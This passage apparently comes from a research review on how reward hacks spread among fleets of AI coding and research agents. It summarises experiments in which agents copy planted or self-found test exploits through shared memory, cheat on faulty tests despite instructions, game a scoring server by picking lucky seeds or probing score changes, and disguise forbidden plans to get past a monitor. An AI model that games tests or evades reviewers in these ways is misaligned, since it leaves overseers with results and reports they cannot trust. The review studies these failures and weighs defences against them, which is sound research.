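| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 40.9% |

The columns aren't directly comparable. The first and third give the share of submissions that were hacks. The second gives the share of initially failed problems with at least one hack. The fourth gives the share of all problems with at least one hack when the clean model had up to 16 attempts.

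The shared memory is closest to the notebook in earlier examples. The source and the clean model solved the same 12 problems in turn. After each problem, both submissions and their test results went into a memory that the clean model could read. Six of the 14 clean models never adopted the Qwen source's hack with the shared memory. The others mostly adopted it less often than they did after ten solutions, probably in part because the memory started empty and also contained the clean model's own work.

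A model that resists hacks shared through one channel may not resist them through another. Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever copied the hack from the Qwen source's code, perhaps because it didn't see how to use it, but it often followed instructions in a shared plan. We therefore can't infer much about a model's resistance to shared advice from tests of its resistance to shared code.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the hack survives without its source. In a chain of six clean agents, each agent read passing solutions from the one before. Over the full set of problems, honest solutions generally replaced the hacks. But on problems that a model working alone solved at most half the time, the hacks persisted in several chains, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the early-exit hack became more common.

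The hack also became more persuasive as agents passed it on. Later agents in the Gemini chains buried the early exit in otherwise normal code and added comments that justified it. Qwen3-235B produced hacks in 15.6% of submissions after reading ten solutions from the original Gemma source, but in 87.1% after reading ten from the sixth Gemini agent in a chain. So improvements did accumulate, but only in the presentation of a known exploit that no agent had to discover.

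### The propagation factor

Whether a rare exploit spreads or dies out along such a chain depends on what Hu and colleagues call the propagation factor:

R = kθ/u.

Here k is the number of earlier solutions each agent reads, θ is the probability that an agent produces the exploit after seeing exactly one example of it, and u is the probability that an agent that has seen no exploit passes the test.

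Suppose each agent reads five shared solutions, and 1% of shared solutions are exploits. About 5% of agents then see one. If θ is 0.1, a tenth of those agents produce exploits, which is about 0.5% of all attempts. On a hard problem with u = 0.25, about 25% of attempts pass without an exploit. Since agents share only passing solutions, exploits make up 0.5 out of every 25.5 shared solutions in the next round, or about 2%. This is double their earlier share, which matches R = 5 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 2. On an easier problem with u = 0.8, R is about 0.6 and the share falls from 1% to about 0.6%.

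Exploits spread more easily on hard problems because few honest solutions pass to dilute them. Difficulty may also change θ, for example if an agent that can't solve the problem is more willing to copy. Another experiment in the paper shows the same dilution. A clean model received four candidate solutions, one of them from a source, and wrote the team's final answer. Claude Opus 4.7 delivered the Qwen source's hack in 23.1% of cases when no honest candidate had passed the test, and in 0.4% when at least one had.

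On hard problems, the estimated R for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the hacked examples included comments justifying the hack, and below one when they didn't. The estimate was also below one on the full set of problems, where the hacks did die out.

The researchers then tested the formula by adding correct solutions to the chain. It predicted that the hacks would stop spreading once about 53% of the candidate solutions were added this way. With no added solutions, the hacks spread, and at 36% they persisted. They declined at 53% and 69%, and in the 69% condition all three chains had stopped sharing hacks by the third agent. Adding verified solutions to a shared store therefore looks like a good remedy, but it is easiest for problems that somebody can already solve, and exploits spread least on those problems.

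R describes only how an exploit starts to spread. Even when R is below one, an exploit that is already common can spread through most of a fleet, because an agent may be much more likely to copy an exploit after seeing several examples than after seeing one. The formula also assumes that no agent finds the exploit independently. It can estimate how fast a known exploit spreads through a fleet, but not how likely the fleet is to find one.

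### Reviewers that also reject honest work

In the study's simplest defence, the coding agent checked its own work before each submission. It had to consider whether its program solved the problem or only passed the test, and rewrite it if necessary. This reduced hacking for every model, but most models still produced some hacks.

Separate reviewers did better and blocked most hacks, though most reviewers let more through when told that all tests had passed. When the other agents received the reviewers' objections and could try again after up to four rejections, every reviewer reduced the number of hacks in the final work, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero. These strict reviewers also rejected some solutions that the researchers had confirmed as genuine.

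Such mistakes waste work and also remove honest solutions that would have diluted the exploits. If a reviewer accepts a fraction a of exploits and a fraction b of other passing solutions, the propagation factor becomes R × a/b. With R at 3.4, a reviewer that accepts 90% of honest solutions has to accept fewer than 26% of exploits to stop them from spreading, and one that accepts only half of honest solutions has to accept fewer than 15%.

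### Cheating that nobody planted

Hu and colleagues chose the exploits in advance and trained the sources to use them. In one experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), the agents came up with the first cheats themselves. Each programming problem had one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

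Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted. In the first round, 33% cheated although the record was still empty. A further experiment traced this early cheating to one sentence in the team's instructions, rather than to the shared record. The sentence explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents who read it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

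The shared record helped spread cheats. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap might reflect differences between problems, but in experiments, planting one accepted cheat in the record also raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

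Marking a cheat as rejected gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Deleting rejected entries may work better than labelling them, but Vaid did not test that. Honest entries can also encourage cheating if they show honest attempts failing. Of the agents who saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

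Warnings from other agents helped if they came early. When the record did not label the cheat, a warning in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. An operator who wants agents to report exploits to one another would do well to allow time for objections before acceptance.

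Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on a second, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The spread evidently depends heavily on the task, and two problems are too few to show what a typical fleet would do.

Cheating spread only weakly through notes. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. This is mildly reassuring about shared stores that hold summaries instead of full transcripts.

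In all of these experiments, an agent could cheat easily by writing a line of code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. The record therefore mainly affected whether agents were willing to cheat, though it may also have shown them how. The results support the concern that one exploit can spread to many instances, but the experiments didn't test whether instances can assemble an exploit that none of them could have found alone.

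*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) comes a little closer to showing accumulation, though only within single agents. Each agent played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle, keeping its memory between games, in an environment that contained a way to access the hidden solution. Three models often needed several games to discover this, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Two other models never did. Limiting each game separately would not have addressed the cause, because the discovery depended on what the agent remembered from earlier games.

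### Nine research agents and a shared forum

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a search that built on shared results. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find better ways to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. The agents posted findings to a forum, stored their code where the others could download it, and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

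Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, after about 800 hours of combined work that cost $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two tasks the agents had not used to develop it, so its success did not come only from gaming the original score. The method brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

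*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents gamed the score in several ways, none of which the researchers had predicted. Some found shortcuts in the data. On the mathematics task, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents could run the programs they were supposed to judge. Others exploited the scoring server. They trained many versions that differed only in their random starting point and kept the one that happened to score highest, or they changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct answer from the change in the score. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

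Capping submissions suppressed the gaming only when the cap was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. The theory of reused test sets would predict this, since an agent with a precise score needs only one extra submission to learn one more answer. A less precise score, such as the one-bit feedback that Bertran and colleagues tested, might work better than a cap.

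Each of the nine agents began with a different, deliberately vague research direction. When the researchers left these directions out, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Sharing can narrow a search if everyone copies the current leader, but copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas without sharing. The comparison can't separate these two causes because it varied the starting directions and not the forum.

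*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, found that different starting points do not always help. In one experiment, five agents each started with a different idea from a human researcher for making a model resist harmful requests. The agents explored more widely at first, but this advantage had disappeared after about 20 proposed methods, and the final result was no better than with a single idea or none. Converging on one idea could cause a fleet of agents to overlook exploits elsewhere, but if that idea happens to be an exploit, the fleet could develop it faster.

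### The same agents with and without communication

None of these experiments tested whether the same agents find more new exploits with a shared forum than without one. Hu and colleagues supplied the exploits, Vaid's cheat needed only one step, and Anthropic's nine agents had a forum throughout. Three other comparisons did test agents with and without communication, but they measured task performance, not cheating.

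In one comparison, from the August follow-up, Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a team of five agents that were trying to make a small model less sycophantic. The agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1% without it. This is weak evidence, because each version was run only once and results can differ by more than 6.2 percentage points between runs of the same version.

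The follow-up did check for cheating in the teams that had a forum. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent retrained the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In others, agents imitated the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three of its leaderboard. Agents had less opportunity to cheat than in the earlier set-up because they submitted trained models instead of predictions, never saw the test examples, and needed a monitor to approve their code before each run.

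The second comparison, *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), tested teams of four communicating agents against four separate agents at equal cost. The teams did 13% better on one programming task and slightly worse on another, and their progress still levelled off. Fleets may therefore gain much less from a shared store than the formulas for perfect sharing allow.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. Their agents, based on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, worked for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as writing a formal proof or faster programs for graphics processors. Some worked alone, others in teams of ten that shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles. On eight of the tasks, one team of ten did better on average than the best of ten separate agents. With 100 agents, the best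 of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on ten tasks. On the formal proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

One of the tasks, attacking a web browser, was the closest of these comparisons to a joint search for flaws. It was scored from 0 to 16. A single agent averaged 3.75, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, so the best of ten separate agents would score about 4.9 on average. Teams of ten averaged 5.4. With 100 agents, dividing them into teams raised the expected best score by 17%. Sharing therefore helped these agents break into a system, though by far less than in the five-step example. A browser flaw is also a different target from an error in a world model, and the agents had instructions to look for it.

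Connecting more agents helped only up to a point. Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 agents on four tasks. It did worse than ten separate teams of ten on all four, and on two it also did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. A developer who splits a fleet into small teams to contain exploits may therefore lose little useful performance. But the split may also make the fleet better at finding exploits, because it then makes several independent searches instead of one.
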